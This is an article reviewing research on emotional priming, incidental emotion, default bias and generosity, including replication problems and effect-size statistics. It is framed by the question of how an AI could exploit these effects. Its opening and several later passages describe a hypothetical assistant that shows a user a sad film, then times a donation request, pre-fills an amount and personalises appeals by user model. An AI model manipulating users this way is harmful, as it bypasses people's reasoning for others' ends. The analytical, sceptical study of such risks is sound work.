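# How emotional priming and cognitive biases shift giving and decisions, and how a capable AI could exploit them

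## Priming, incidental emotion and how their effects are measured

Emotional priming occurs when something a person has just seen or felt influences a later, unrelated decision. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, usually by putting volunteers into a good or bad mood and then asking them, for example, to name a price, do a favour or share some of their money. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) too, because software selects much of what people watch and read, and a chatbot can also make the request.

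Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant for something short to watch, and it picks a film about an old man whose dog has died. While she is still a little tearful at the end, the assistant asks whether she would like to give £10 to a children's hospital. She learned nothing about the hospital from the film, so if she gives more than she would have after a documentary about bridges, the film increased her gift without giving her a reason to give more. She might instead give less, and psychologists have theories that predict either outcome.

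### Primes, emotions and manipulation

The film in this example is a *prime*, a stimulus that people encounter before a decision and that may affect the decision without being a reason for it. *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 351 studies whose primes included religious words and a faint image of $100 bills behind an instruction screen. According to *Priming* (2026), a critique of that analysis on the blog Replication Index, 84% of the effects in the analysis came from primes that people could consciously see. The controversial claim is that people overlook the connection between the prime and what they do next. Only 38% of the effects came from studies that checked for this by questioning participants step by step afterwards.

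"Priming" refers to two different claims. *Semantic priming* is faster recognition of a word or idea after a related one. For example, people recognise "doctor" sooner after "nurse" than after "cat". *Social priming* is the claim that subtle cues change later judgements or behaviour. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, cite an experiment in which people primed with the word "professor" did 13% better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans". Semantic priming is uncontroversial, but independent teams have mostly failed to reproduce social priming. The tearful viewer fits neither description well, because what might change her gift is an emotion. Failures to reproduce word-priming effects don't settle whether emotions carry over into decisions.

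Her sadness is an *incidental emotion*, a feeling present during a decision but caused by something unrelated to it. If the film had shown a child on the hospital's wards, her pity would have been an *integral emotion*, one caused by the decision or its object. In *Emotion and Decision Making*, a review of 35 years of research, Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014) treat integral emotion as a defensible input to a choice, though it can mislead, as when fear of flying leads someone to drive instead, which is more dangerous. Incidental emotion has no such justification, and its influence on a later, unrelated choice is called the *carryover effect*. Real appeals often mix the two kinds of feeling, but Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) found that researchers had seldom studied them together, so little is known about their combined effect.

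A *cognitive bias* is a systematic tendency, which need not involve emotion, to judge or choose in ways that depart from logic, the evidence or one's own aims. For example, people tend to keep whatever option they already have, which is why employers who automatically enrol new staff in a pension plan end up with many more savers. An assistant that filled in "£10" before the viewer had thought of a figure would be relying on this kind of bias.

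Persuasion by reasons differs from priming. Instead of showing the film, the assistant could have told the viewer what £10 buys on a children's ward, and she could have checked that claim, weighed it and rejected it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this type of appeal by instructing an AI model to ask for donations to Save the Children using concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Such claims can be false, and a listener fooled by a lie has not really weighed anything. Even so, if such an appeal succeeds, that is evidence about the effects of argument and information, and very little evidence about priming.

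*Manipulation* is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it instead of giving reasons. It is easy to confuse with *covert influence*, whose existence or aim is hidden from the person influenced. A chatbot with a secret sponsor is covert but not manipulative in this sense if it offers good arguments. A sad advertisement can be manipulative even when its aim is obvious. The dog film would be both if the assistant chose it to make the viewer more willing to give money.

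The assistant might also have known that this viewer gives after sad films and that her sister does not. A system's *user model* is what it has stored or inferred about one person, including traits, history, present mood and past responses. *Personalisation* means using that model to choose the content or timing of a message.

### The argument in four links

The worry that a capable AI could exploit all this rests on a chain of four claims:

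1. Exposure to a stimulus changes a person's state.
2. The changed state alters a choice.
3. A system can control the exposure and the moment of the choice.
4. The system can tell who will respond to what.

The first is less trivial than it looks. Berkowitz (1987), in *Mood, Self-Awareness, and Willingness to Help*, had 108 women read 50 printed statements that grew steadily more elated, grew steadily more depressed or stayed bland. The elated statements raised mood, but the depressed ones, some of them very bleak, left readers feeling no different from those who read the bland ones. Even in a laboratory, where exposure is about as controlled as it can be, other influences can outweigh the prime. Berkowitz dropped 36 further participants because the student who ran their sessions was so friendly that her manner affected them more than the statements did.

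If a film affects giving only through sadness, a weaker effect on sadness means a weaker effect on giving. If the film raises sadness by one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ), and each standard deviation of sadness raises giving by 0.2 standard deviations, then the film raises giving by 0.2 standard deviations. If it raises sadness by only half as much, giving rises by 0.1 standard deviations.

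Timing matters because feelings fade. Lerner and colleagues describe an experiment in which induced anger changed people's decisions immediately but had no effect after a ten-minute delay, although they suspect such a clear result may be rare. A charity that buys a television slot cannot know what its viewers felt a minute earlier, whereas an AI assistant could show someone a film that induces an emotion and make its request right afterward.

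The fourth link would set an AI system apart from an ordinary advertiser. Suppose a sad film makes half the population give more and the other half give less by the same amount. An experiment on everyone would find an average effect of zero, but a system that could tell the halves apart could exploit both responses. There are hints that people do differ. In one study that Lerner and colleagues review, people who were good at understanding emotions were less swayed than others by irrelevant anxiety when estimating risk, once the experimenters had told them where the anxiety came from. But a system could use such differences only if they were large, stable and visible to it in advance, and an average effect of zero far more often means that there was no effect to exploit.

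### Why a feeling might change a choice

Psychologists have several accounts of the second link, and the differences between them matter in practice because anyone who wants to use a mood has to know which way it will shift a decision.

Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, proposes that people often judge something by asking, "How do I feel about this?" They are better at noticing a feeling than its source, so they can mistake sadness left over from a film for a reaction to a children's hospital charity. The influence should disappear when they trace the mood to the film. It also depends on the question they are trying to answer. Sadness could count against the charity if the viewer is asking whether she likes it, but in its favour if she is asking how badly off the children are. In Schwarz's example, a happy person reading a sad story may decide that it isn't a good sad story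 because a good one would have made them sadder.

Lerner and Keltner, who devised the *appraisal-tendency* framework, consider it too crude to sort feelings into good and bad. In their framework, an emotion comes with a judgement of the situation on six dimensions: how certain it seems, how pleasant it is, how much attention and how much effort it calls for, whether people or circumstances control it, and whether somebody else is responsible. That judgement then affects how people judge the next, unrelated situation. Anger goes with certainty and blame on other people, and fear with uncertainty and a lack of control, so angry people tend to see less risk in the world and fearful people more. Sadness directs attention to circumstances. In an experiment by Small and Lerner, angry participants allotted less to welfare recipients than participants in a neutral state did, and sad participants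 allotted more. The effect vanished when participants had to do a second mental task at the same time, which suggests that it depended on how much thought they could give the decision.

According to the *mood maintenance* account, people in a good mood help because helping is pleasant and prolongs the mood, so they should avoid help that would spoil it. Forest, Clark and colleagues (1979), in *Helping as a function of feeling state*, found that when the task was unpleasant, people in a good mood helped less than people in a neutral or bad one. They attributed this instead to a sense of power that comes with good feelings and leaves people freer to refuse. *Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny* reports a related result for reading, in which happy people examined an uplifting message more closely than sad people did, and a depressing message less closely. A fundraiser who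 cheers people up and then shows them a famine may therefore lose their attention.

Adults who feel bad help others in order to cheer themselves up, because they have learned that helping feels good. Berkowitz says this is most likely when the help is easy to give and seems likely to work, the person has reason to think their mood can change, and the mood is not especially strong. In 1984, Manucia, Baumann and Cialdini tested whether people need to believe their mood can change. They gave participants a dummy pill and told some of them it would keep their mood from changing for a while. Kivetz and Kivetz recount in *Reconciling Mood Congruency and Mood Regulation* that sad people helped more than people in a neutral mood only if they believed their mood could still lift. Sadness also made older children more generous but young children less generous, presumably because the young ones had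 not yet learned that giving is rewarding.

| Account | Happy person | Sad person | What should remove the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings as information | Gives more, if the mood passes for liking | Gives less, if the mood passes for dislike | Tracing the mood to its real source |
| Appraisal tendencies | Depends on the emotion: pride and surprise differ | Gives more to people who seem victims of circumstance | A choice unrelated to the emotion's theme |
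| Mood maintenance | Gives more if giving is pleasant, less if it is not | No prediction | A request that cannot affect the mood |
| Relief of a bad mood | No prediction | Gives more | Belief that the mood cannot change |

The accounts conflict most over sadness. Many researchers hold that a mood brings matching thoughts to mind, an effect they call *mood congruency*. Sad people should then think worse of the person asking and help less, whereas the relief account predicts that they will help more. Both predictions have some experimental support. Kivetz and Kivetz try to reconcile them through *psychological distance*. They propose that people manage their mood when an outcome is real, near and likely, because it can make them feel better now, and that otherwise their judgement just shifts in the direction of the mood. If so, sadness should increase immediate gifts and reduce pledges for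 next year. But they tested the idea on choices between luxuries and necessities and on judgements of job candidates, so applying it to donations is a guess. The accounts mostly agree that happy people help more, except when the task is unpleasant.

### From pennies to effect sizes

Researchers can measure generosity by giving people real money to keep or share. In the *dictator game*, one participant receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to pass to a recipient who has no say, and the researchers record the amount passed. The game is simple and cheap to run, but the situation is odd because people seldom get money from a stranger who also invites them to share it. Other experiments let participants donate part of their payment to a real charity. The fundraising study by Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and measured the share they donated in *percentage points*,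 which are units on a scale from 0 to 100. A one-point rise therefore equals one extra penny per person, on average. This average can rise because more people give or because givers give more, so it helps to know which. Berkowitz instead measured help as labour, counting the pages of sums each participant worked through for the experimenter.

Studies measure outcomes in different units, such as pennies or pages of sums, so researchers convert results to an *effect size*. The most common is *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. If donations from a £1 bonus have a standard deviation of 40 points, a film that raises the average by 4 points has a d of 0.10. Dai and colleagues report an average d of 0.37 for primes on behaviour, which would be about 15 points on that scale. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the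 primed group would outscore a randomly chosen person from the control group about 60 times in 100, compared with 50 if the prime had no effect. An earlier pooled analysis estimated a d of 0.80 for semantic priming.

Some studies report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things are unrelated. With two groups of equal size the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so that r = 0.13 gives 0.26 / 0.99, or a d of about 0.26. The same r squared is 0.017, which means that the prime accounts for under 2% of the variation in what people did. Both numbers describe one result, and an author who wants it to sound large or small can choose between them.

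### Small samples and the published record

An experiment can miss a real effect simply by having too few people in it. By convention researchers call a result *significant* if a difference that large, in either direction, would turn up less than 5% of the time when there was no true effect. The *power* of a study is its chance of reaching significance when the effect is real, and the usual target is 80%. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

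n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% target. A d of 0.37 therefore needs about 115 people per group. A d of 0.10 needs about 1,570, or more than 3,000 in all, because halving an effect quadruples the sample. Few psychology laboratories can recruit on that scale. A platform with a hundred million users could do it in minutes, so a company could measure, and use, effects far too small for the academic literature to detect.

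Most of the classic priming studies were far smaller than this. Replication Index points out that groups of 20 to 40 are too small for effects between 0.29 and 0.37. Groups of that size have roughly a 15% to 40% chance of detecting such effects. The original experiments that Mac Giolla and colleagues examined averaged 63 participants, or about 31 per group if there were two groups.

Low power does much more harm when positive results tend to be published and null results don't, a pattern known as *publication bias*. If 100 experiments each have 31 people per group and the true d is 0.37, about 30 of them will be significant. With groups that small, the difference has to exceed roughly 0.5 to be significant, so all 30 overstate the true effect, and their average is about 0.66. If the true effect is 0.10, only about six experiments will be significant, with an average of about 0.6. If there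 is no effect, two or three will be significant in the predicted direction by chance, and they will also average about 0.6.

So a reader who sees only the successful experiments will see much the same effect size whether the true effect is respectable, tiny or absent. The original experiments in Mac Giolla and colleagues' review had an average d of 0.72, but we can infer little about the true effect from that average alone. When researchers repeated the experiments, generally with more people, the average dropped to 0.14.

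A *meta-analysis*, which pools many studies into one estimate, inherits the problem. Statistical corrections help, but they rest on assumptions about how many null results are missing and why. This is the core of the dispute between Dai and colleagues, who regard their estimate of 0.37 as robust, and Replication Index, which does not. Two practices address the problem in the studies themselves. *Preregistration* means publicly fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before seeing the data, so that researchers cannot try several outcomes and report the one that worked, or decide afterwards whose data to leave out. A *close replication* repeats an experiment using the original method as nearly as possible. Neither practice fixes low power, so a preregistered replication with 30 people per group would still miss a true effect of 0.37 about two times in three.

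## Sadness, disgust and the prices people set

In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), Lerner, Small and Loewenstein tested whether a sad or disgusting film could change the price people put on a set of highlighter pens. Earlier experiments had shown that specific emotions carry over into unrelated judgements, such as estimates of risk. None had tested whether this still happens when people's own money depends on their answer, which might have made the effect disappear.

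The 199 participants, most of them students at Carnegie Mellon University, sat in private cubicles. The experimenter told them they would do two short studies, one by a psychologist and one by an economist. In the first, on "imagination", they watched a film clip of about four minutes. One group saw the death of a boy's mentor in *The Champ*, another saw a man use a filthy toilet in *Trainspotting*, and a control group saw fish on the Great Barrier Reef. To strengthen the emotion, the sadness and disgust groups then wrote about how they would feel in the situation they had watched. The control group wrote about their daily activities.

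In the second study, half the participants owned the pens, having received them at the start. They filled in a form with 28 lines, choosing on each between keeping the pens and trading them for a sum that rose from $0.50 to $14. The other half had seen the pens but did not own them, and chose between getting the pens and getting the same sums. The sum at which a person switches from pens to money is a *selling price* for an owner and a *choice price* for a non-owner. At the end, the experimenters picked one line at random and carried out the participant's choice on it, so participants could lose out by exaggerating. Someone who valued the pens at $4 but held out for $6 would go home with the pens instead of $5 if the $5 line was picked.

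Lerner and colleagues used choice prices instead of buying prices because a buyer has to hand over money, and feelings about losing it might affect the result. Owners and non-owners both chose between the same pen and the same sums of money.

Owners normally ask for more money for an item than non-owners would give up to get it, a bias economists call the *endowment effect*. In the control group, owners wanted $4.80 for the pens and non-owners valued them at $3.70, but disgust removed this gap and sadness reversed it.

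| Film | Average selling price | Average choice price | Who valued the pens more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $4.80 | $3.70 | Owners |
| Disgusting | $2.74 | About $3 | No reliable difference |
| Sad | $3.06 | $4.57 | Non-owners |

Lerner and colleagues give only the neutral prices as numbers and plot the others. Three of the other figures come from WSJ Classroom Edition (2004), which has $4.58 for the neutral selling price, so they may be slightly off. The $3 is inferred from the overall average of $3.64, assuming equal group sizes.

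The published *t* statistics (a difference between averages divided by its standard error) make it possible to estimate effect sizes. For two groups of similar size,

d ≈ 2t / √(N − 2)

where N is the number of people in both groups together. Disgust lowered selling prices with a d of about 0.86, and sadness lowered them with a d of about 0.73. Sadness raised choice prices with a d of about 0.49. These are large effects for a four-minute film and a writing task, but each group had only about 33 people, and the rise in choice prices barely reached significance. Even the endowment effect in the control group passed only a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone, although plenty of other experiments have found it. The reversal after the sad film was much clearer.

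### Why two unpleasant emotions have different effects

The predictions came from the appraisal-tendency framework. In this framework, a person appraises an event, for example as a loss that nobody can undo. The appraisal produces an emotion, and the emotion brings a goal that would help the person deal with the event. Both the appraisal and the goal can outlast the event. When the person later makes an unrelated decision, the old appraisal affects how they see it, and they unknowingly pursue the old goal if the decision allows it. The effect of an emotion therefore depends on what the next decision allows a person to do, as well as on how unpleasant the emotion is.

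Disgust comes from being too close to something repellent, and it makes people want to get rid of what they have and take in nothing new. Owners can get rid of the pens by selling them at a low price, and non-owners can avoid them by taking money instead, even a small sum. The effect should be larger for owners because they already have the pens. The results pointed in that direction but fell just short of statistical significance.

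Sadness comes from loss and helplessness, and it makes people want to change their circumstances. Owners can do that by selling the pens and non-owners by getting them, so sadness should lower selling prices and raise choice prices. Lerner and colleagues point to evidence that compulsive shoppers tend to be depressed and that shopping lifts their mood.

Three of the four shifts in the experiment fit a much simpler theory, that people in a bad mood put a lower value on everything. The exception is that sad people who did not own the pens set higher prices than non-owners in a neutral mood. They also set far higher prices than disgusted non-owners, but the simple theory could explain that gap if the toilet scene put people in a worse mood. The rise above the neutral price is therefore the best evidence that sadness does more than lower people's spirits, but it is also statistically the weakest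 result and the one that most needed repeating.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Lerner and colleagues mention a second study of their own that replicated the selling-price results, but they don't describe it. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, tested the crucial rise in choice prices on 111 students. They replaced *The Champ* with a 12-minute clip from *Steel Magnolias*, and the pens with a water bottle. Sad participants valued the bottle at $6.42 on average and other participants at $5.35, a statistically significant difference (d = 0.40). Pooling this with the 2004 result gave a d of 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.77), so the true effect could be slight or large.

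Half of the participants in this replication also got buttered popcorn and a drink during the film. Garg and colleagues expected the treat to make up for the sense of loss and so weaken the effect of sadness. The treat had no reliable influence, and the averages went in the opposite direction. Sadness added $1.56 to the price among people with popcorn and $0.61 among people without it. The group without popcorn was closest to the original experiment, and its difference corresponds to a d of about 0.23. With about 27 people in each cell, this may well be noise, but it is a reason not to treat 0.40 as settled.

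The replication is encouraging but modest, and Lerner was an author of both papers. Detecting a true d of 0.43 with 80% power takes about 85 people per group. Garg and colleagues had about 55 because they set their sample size by the time available, and they call for larger studies, ideally across several laboratories. They did not test selling prices or disgust, so the replication does not show whether sadness and disgust remove or reverse the endowment effect.

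One published carryover effect of disgust disappeared in larger samples. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?*, by Kugler, Noussair and Hatch, repeated three earlier experiments in which disgusted people had behaved less ethically. It used 1,239 participants, three ways of inducing disgust and three measures of behaviour, and found no effect in any of the experiments. This doesn't contradict the finding about pen prices, because unethical behaviour has no obvious connection with expelling an object.

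### Pointing out where the mood came from

None of the participants in the 2004 study guessed that the film was supposed to affect their prices. If they had, the effect might have disappeared. Schwarz and Clore tested this possibility in two experiments, which they published in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* and look back on in *Mood as Information* (2003). Schwarz's idea that people consult their feelings when they judge something grew out of this work.

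In the first experiment, 61 students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, wrote about a happy or sad event in their lives, and then rated their overall life satisfaction. The experimenters told some of them that the room had made earlier students tense and depressed, told others that it had made students elated, and told the rest neither. Recalling a sad event lowered life satisfaction, but had little effect on people who could blame the room for how they felt. Sad people who believed that the room should have cheered them up took their sadness more seriously. What happy people had heard about the room made no difference to their ratings, perhaps because people feel less need to explain a good mood.

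This design also addressed mood congruency as a rival explanation. All the sad participants had written about sad events, so if memories that matched their mood had caused their harsh judgements, a story about the room should have made no difference.

In the second experiment, an interviewer who pretended to be calling from out of town telephoned 84 students, either on the first sunny days of spring or during a later spell of rain. Students called on sunny days rated their life satisfaction at 6.57 out of 10, compared with 4.86 for those called on rainy days. The gap disappeared if the interviewer first asked, as an aside, how the weather was down there. Students who had just thought about the rain apparently stopped treating their gloom as evidence about how their lives were going, so noticing one's mood might be a defence against this kind of influence.

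The study compared two kinds of weather and three versions of the call, so each average came from about 14 people. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that the 1.7-point gap is larger than the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse. Large surveys have found no weather effect close to that size. Simonsohn cites Lucas and Lawless's analysis of answers from a million Americans, in which weather had no effect on life satisfaction, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

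Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015), in *Subjective wellbeing*, followed the same people in Australia from year to year, matched their answers to the weather near their homes, and reported robust evidence that sunshine raises life satisfaction. Simonsohn describes the effect in the same data as "basically zero". Both descriptions can be right, since with around 90,000 answers even a tiny effect is statistically significant. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) reports a similar result from a Chinese survey of nearly 30,000 people, who were slightly more satisfied on sunnier days.

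Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about mistaking the source of a mood, not about the weather. The objection has some force, because the surveys did not measure mood and can't show whether mentioning the weather removes the effect unless interviewers mention it to some people and not to others. Simonsohn agrees that the theory could still hold, and Feddersen and colleagues found some support for it. Sunshine affected answers about life as a whole but hardly any answers about specific matters such as work, home or health, and its effect shrank as people became more experienced with the survey. That fits the idea that people rely on their mood when a question is hard. But the original estimate of the weather effect was far too big. Everyday stimuli may barely change people's mood, leaving little to carry over into their judgments.

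### A frightening film and a food scare

Laboratory film clips usually aim to induce a single emotion, whereas news of a real disaster can cause fear, disgust, sadness and anger together. Masters, Lloyd and Starmer compared the two in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?* (2025). They divided 186 students at the University of Nottingham among three films. The control group watched the Great Barrier Reef footage. Another group watched a scene from *The Shining* in which a boy looks for his mother in an empty corridor, a standard way of inducing fear. The third watched news reports about the BSE or "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s, when scientists linked infected beef to a rare and fatal brain disease in people. All three groups then did a short writing task.

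Next, the students valued two lotteries with a prize of £12. In the risky one, they knew the chance of winning was 50%. In the ambiguous one, they drew from a bag of red and blue discs without knowing how many of each it held. For each lottery they made 25 choices between playing and taking a guaranteed sum, and one choice counted for real money. A more cautious person gives up the lottery for a smaller sum.

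The films mostly induced the intended emotions. *The Shining* raised fear by 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 8 and left other unpleasant emotions almost unchanged, while the BSE film raised fear and disgust by about one point each. *The Shining* had no significant effect on the average value participants placed on either lottery. The BSE film lowered the average value of the ambiguous lottery by £0.59 and that of the risky one by £0.48, though the second drop was not significant. Men and women responded differently, which these averages don't show.

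| Change from the control group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining*, risky lottery | −£0.49 | +£0.04 |
| *The Shining*, ambiguous lottery | −£0.76 (significant) | −£0.30 |
| BSE reports, risky lottery | −£0.91 (significant) | −£0.10 |
| BSE reports, ambiguous lottery | −£1.18 (significant) | −£0.11 |

Masters and colleagues conclude that only men were susceptible. Among men who saw the BSE film, the shift was considerable, given that the risky lottery paid £6 on average, and it erased men's usual tendency to take more risks than women. But each group had only about 25 men, and the difference between men's and women's responses to the film was clearly significant only for the ambiguous lottery. It would be rash to base a theory, or a system for targeting people, on this pattern before someone replicates it in a new sample.

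The people who became most frightened were not the most cautious, which counts against the idea that fear itself makes people cautious. *The Shining* frightened women more than men, but women's valuations hardly changed. Among the men, those whose fear rose most were no more cautious than the others. Their caution instead tracked a loss of calm, pleasant feelings, which accounted for nearly all of the film's effect on the risky lottery and over half of its effect on the ambiguous one. This link weakened when Masters and colleagues used the final level of each feeling instead of the change in it. For the BSE film, none of the emotions they measured explained why men became more cautious.

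Self-reports may be too crude to detect the emotion responsible, or emotion may not have been responsible at all. After the BSE film, participants wrote about the risk of catching a similar disease, which may have made them think about danger and uncertainty regardless of what they felt. That would be closer to ordinary priming with ideas than to a carryover effect of emotion, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

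Many earlier studies inferred that fear affects risk taking because, on average, the group that watched a frightening film reported more fear and took fewer risks. But the fear may not have caused the drop in risk taking. In a 2015 experiment on investment professionals, Cohn and colleagues found a link between the two within individuals, but Masters and colleagues cite two later teams that failed to replicate it with other kinds of participants. One of those teams succeeded in frightening people and still saw no change in the risks they took. An AI system that tried to steer people by inducing a chosen emotion could likewise change how they felt without affecting their decisions.

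### How long the influence lasts

Most feelings of this kind fade within minutes, and their direct influence seems to fade with them. In *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making* (2009), Andrade and Ariely tested whether a decision made in that short time could influence later ones. They showed students either a five-minute scene in which an arrogant boss fires an employee, who then smashes the firm's models, or a cheerful scene from *Friends*. The students then played an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. After a rejection, neither gets anything. Nearly all the students in the second role received an unfair offer of $2.50. Of those who had watched the angry scene, 73% rejected it, compared with 40% of the *Friends* group.

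Everyone then spent about 20 minutes on a dull task with neutral pictures. Afterwards, the two groups reported the same levels of anger and happiness. In a second ultimatum game, the students who had received the unfair offer now made the proposals. The once-angry group kept $5.80 of the $10 on average and the once-happy group kept $6.50, a significant difference. In a dictator game right after that, where the other player had to accept, the once-angry group kept $7.00 and the once-happy group $8.00, a difference that fell just short of significance.

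Anger normally makes people less generous, so leftover anger should have led to meaner offers, not fairer ones. Andrade and Ariely suggest that people who had rejected an unfair offer looked back on that choice, concluded that they cared about fairness, and acted accordingly. They might also have expected others to reject unfair offers as they had, but the gap between the groups persisted in the dictator game, where recipients can't reject offers.

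The analysis covers only 51 people. It also has no neutral group, so it can't show whether anger made people fairer or happiness made them greedier. Andrade and Ariely support their explanation by showing that the first decision predicted the second offer, and that the film had no further effect after accounting for that decision. But people who care about fairness would reject bad offers and make good ones anyway, so the first decision could predict the second offer without causing it. The difference between the groups is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to the two films.

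Other work that Andrade and Ariely review suggests when an effect will last. People who received a small free gift at their door were more willing to help a telephone caller, but the effect was gone within about 20 minutes. In another experiment, a mood still affected people's opinion of a political candidate a week later. Those participants knew from the start that they would have to evaluate the candidate, so they probably formed an opinion while the mood lasted and remembered the opinion. Pocheptsova and Novemsky tested this directly and found a lasting effect only when they had told participants to evaluate the object straight after the mood induction. An assistant that showed someone a sad film and asked for money the next day would probably gain nothing from the film. It might gain something if it had asked for an opinion or a small commitment before the feeling wore off.

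## Mood and mindset before a request to give

In the best-known experiment on mood and helping, from 1972, the psychologists Isen and Levin left a ten-cent coin in the coin return of some public telephones. A woman then dropped her papers near people who had just used a public telephone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, 88% of those who had found a coin helped her (14 of 16), compared with 4% of those who had not (1 of 25). The coin was a prime in the strict sense, because finding no money in a telephone is not a sensible reason to refuse help.

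The gap corresponds to a d of nearly 3, whereas Dai and colleagues put the average effect of primes on behaviour at 0.37. If small coins had an effect this large, which is greater than the difference in height between men and women, people would probably have noticed it before psychologists tested it. But luck is a poor explanation, because if the coin made no difference, a gap this wide would occur less than once in a million experiments of the same size. If the true effect is small, something else about the procedure probably separated the two groups.

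Other researchers soon had trouble finding the effect. *Feeling Good and Helping* (1973) reports two field studies in which people who had received an unearned reward were no more helpful afterwards. The researchers made sure that the person asking for help had no apparent connection with the person who gave the reward, and that participants could not copy one another. *The Facilitation of Anonymous Helpfulness by a Fortuitous Pleasant Event* (1975) still added the condition "if replicated" when describing the social importance of the dime result.

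The same year, Levin and Isen reported that people who found a dime were also more likely to mail an apparently lost letter. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, lists one attempt to repeat that result, in which Weyant and Clark (1976) found no such effect. Their finding is direct evidence against the letter experiment, but only indirect evidence against the one with the dropped papers.

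The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against basing conclusions on a few studies of this kind, and argues that a wide range of other evidence shows how sensitive behaviour is to small features of a situation. This is a fair defence of the general claim, but it is less useful to a fundraiser, who needs to know how much a good mood adds to donations.

### Good moods outside the laboratory

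In a field experiment during a pledge drive at a small American liberal arts college, fundraisers asked some graduates to recall a person or event that had benefited them since graduation, and then immediately asked for money. The graduates did not know they were in an experiment. Those who answered the question pledged 92% more on average than those who were not asked it, although the proportion who pledged did not differ significantly.

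Pledges varied widely, and a few large ones can pull up an average, so the researchers also compared medians. The median pledge was $25 with the question and $7.25 without it, a difference significant at the 5% level. The question therefore probably had some effect, but the true increase could be well below 92%. A pledge also costs nothing until the donor pays it.

The feeling may not have been incidental. The question was about life since graduation, but a graduate might remember meeting an old classmate at a reunion. Gratitude for that meeting would be partly gratitude to the college, which is a reason to give to it. The experiment is good evidence that a well-chosen question before a request can increase pledges, but weaker evidence that any pleasant feeling would have the same effect.

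The economists Chan and Wichman looked for the same link in gifts made outside experiments. In The Conversation, they describe analysing tweets from more than 20,000 Twitter users who had posted #iloveWikipedia, a hashtag Wikipedia suggests to people who have just donated. Software rated how positive each tweet was using four scoring systems, and the researchers could compare each score with the same user's other tweets. Donors became more upbeat up to an hour before their gift and returned to their usual mood soon afterwards.

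Chan and Wichman call this the "preheating effect". They contrast it with the *warm glow* theory, in which people give because doing the right thing makes them feel good. A warm glow should appear after the gift, but by then these donors' mood was already falling.

But as they acknowledge, the tweets can't show whether a good mood makes people donate or just makes donors tweet about it. Suppose half of all donors are cheerful when they give, and cheerful donors are twice as likely to post the hashtag. Two-thirds of the donors in the data would be cheerful, even if mood had no influence on giving. The sample contains no one who saw the appeal and chose not to give, so the donors can't be compared with people who declined.

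The good mood might also have come from the decision itself. *Get the happiness out* (Köbrich Leon and Schobin, 2023) cites the Wikipedia result when discussing how people who expect giving to feel good may start to feel good beforehand. The happiness would then be an integral emotion, and showing people a comedy to reproduce it would only copy a side effect of the choice to give.

An experiment can avoid the first problem because the researchers decide whose mood to lift. Chan and Wichman ran one online using the cheery "Hakuna Matata" scene from *The Lion King*. Georgia Tech's *In the Mood for Giving* (2023) presents the experiment and the tweets as a sign that donations may depend more on how people feel before giving than on how they feel afterward. But a link between an uplifting film and giving would not show that the Wikipedia donors gave because they were happy.

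### When a good mood changes who gets the money

Köbrich Leon and Schobin tested the effects of happiness on visitors to a German crowdfunding website for environmental projects. Between August 2018 and February 2019, 1,008 people earned €5 each by completing a survey of about ten minutes. At the end, the software assigned each person to a control group or to one of five "mindfulness" exercises. One group wrote about an event in the past year that had made them happy, a second recalled such an event without writing about it, and a third looked at a picture of four smiling children in untouched nature. The fourth group saw the picture and did the writing exercise, and the fifth saw the picture and did the recall exercise.

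Participants then played an all-or-nothing dictator game with their €5. They could give it to the crowdfunding platform, give it to an environmental organisation unrelated to the survey, or keep it as a voucher for a sustainable online shop.

The exercises had no significant effect on the proportion of people who gave to either charity. If the six groups were of equal size, each had 168 people. With groups that large and half of all participants donating, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 percentage points between one exercise and the control group. It could easily have missed a rise of five points, which would still be useful to a charity. The participants were also highly educated, keen on the environment and already visiting a donation website, so there may have been little room to make them more generous.

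Some of the exercises seemed to affect where the money went. People who had written about a happy event, and those who had recalled an event and seen the picture, were more likely to choose the host platform and less likely to choose the environmental organisation. These two exercises also made people happiest.

This evidence is fragile because the researchers made several comparisons, and each one increases the chance of a false positive. The *Bonferroni correction* accounts for this by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so five comparisons would each have to meet a 1% threshold. The shift towards the host was not significant after this correction, and was only marginally significant after a less strict one.

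The pattern also doesn't fit Köbrich Leon and Schobin's explanation. They expected people who wrote about a happy event to feel closer to the host because they had shared something personal with it. But the people who recalled an event and saw the picture also favoured the host, though they had shared nothing. The group that wrote about an event and saw the picture had shared as much as anyone, yet had the highest proportion of gifts to the environmental organisation. The effect of writing disappeared when the experimenters added a photograph of smiling children, so it may well be noise.

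If the shift is real, it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to steer donations. Suppose 60 out of 100 visitors give €5 each, half of them to the host charity and half to another, so that each charity receives €150. If an exercise meant to make visitors happy moves eight donors to the host, the host receives €190 and the other charity €110. The total is still €300, so a researcher who measured only total giving would find no effect.

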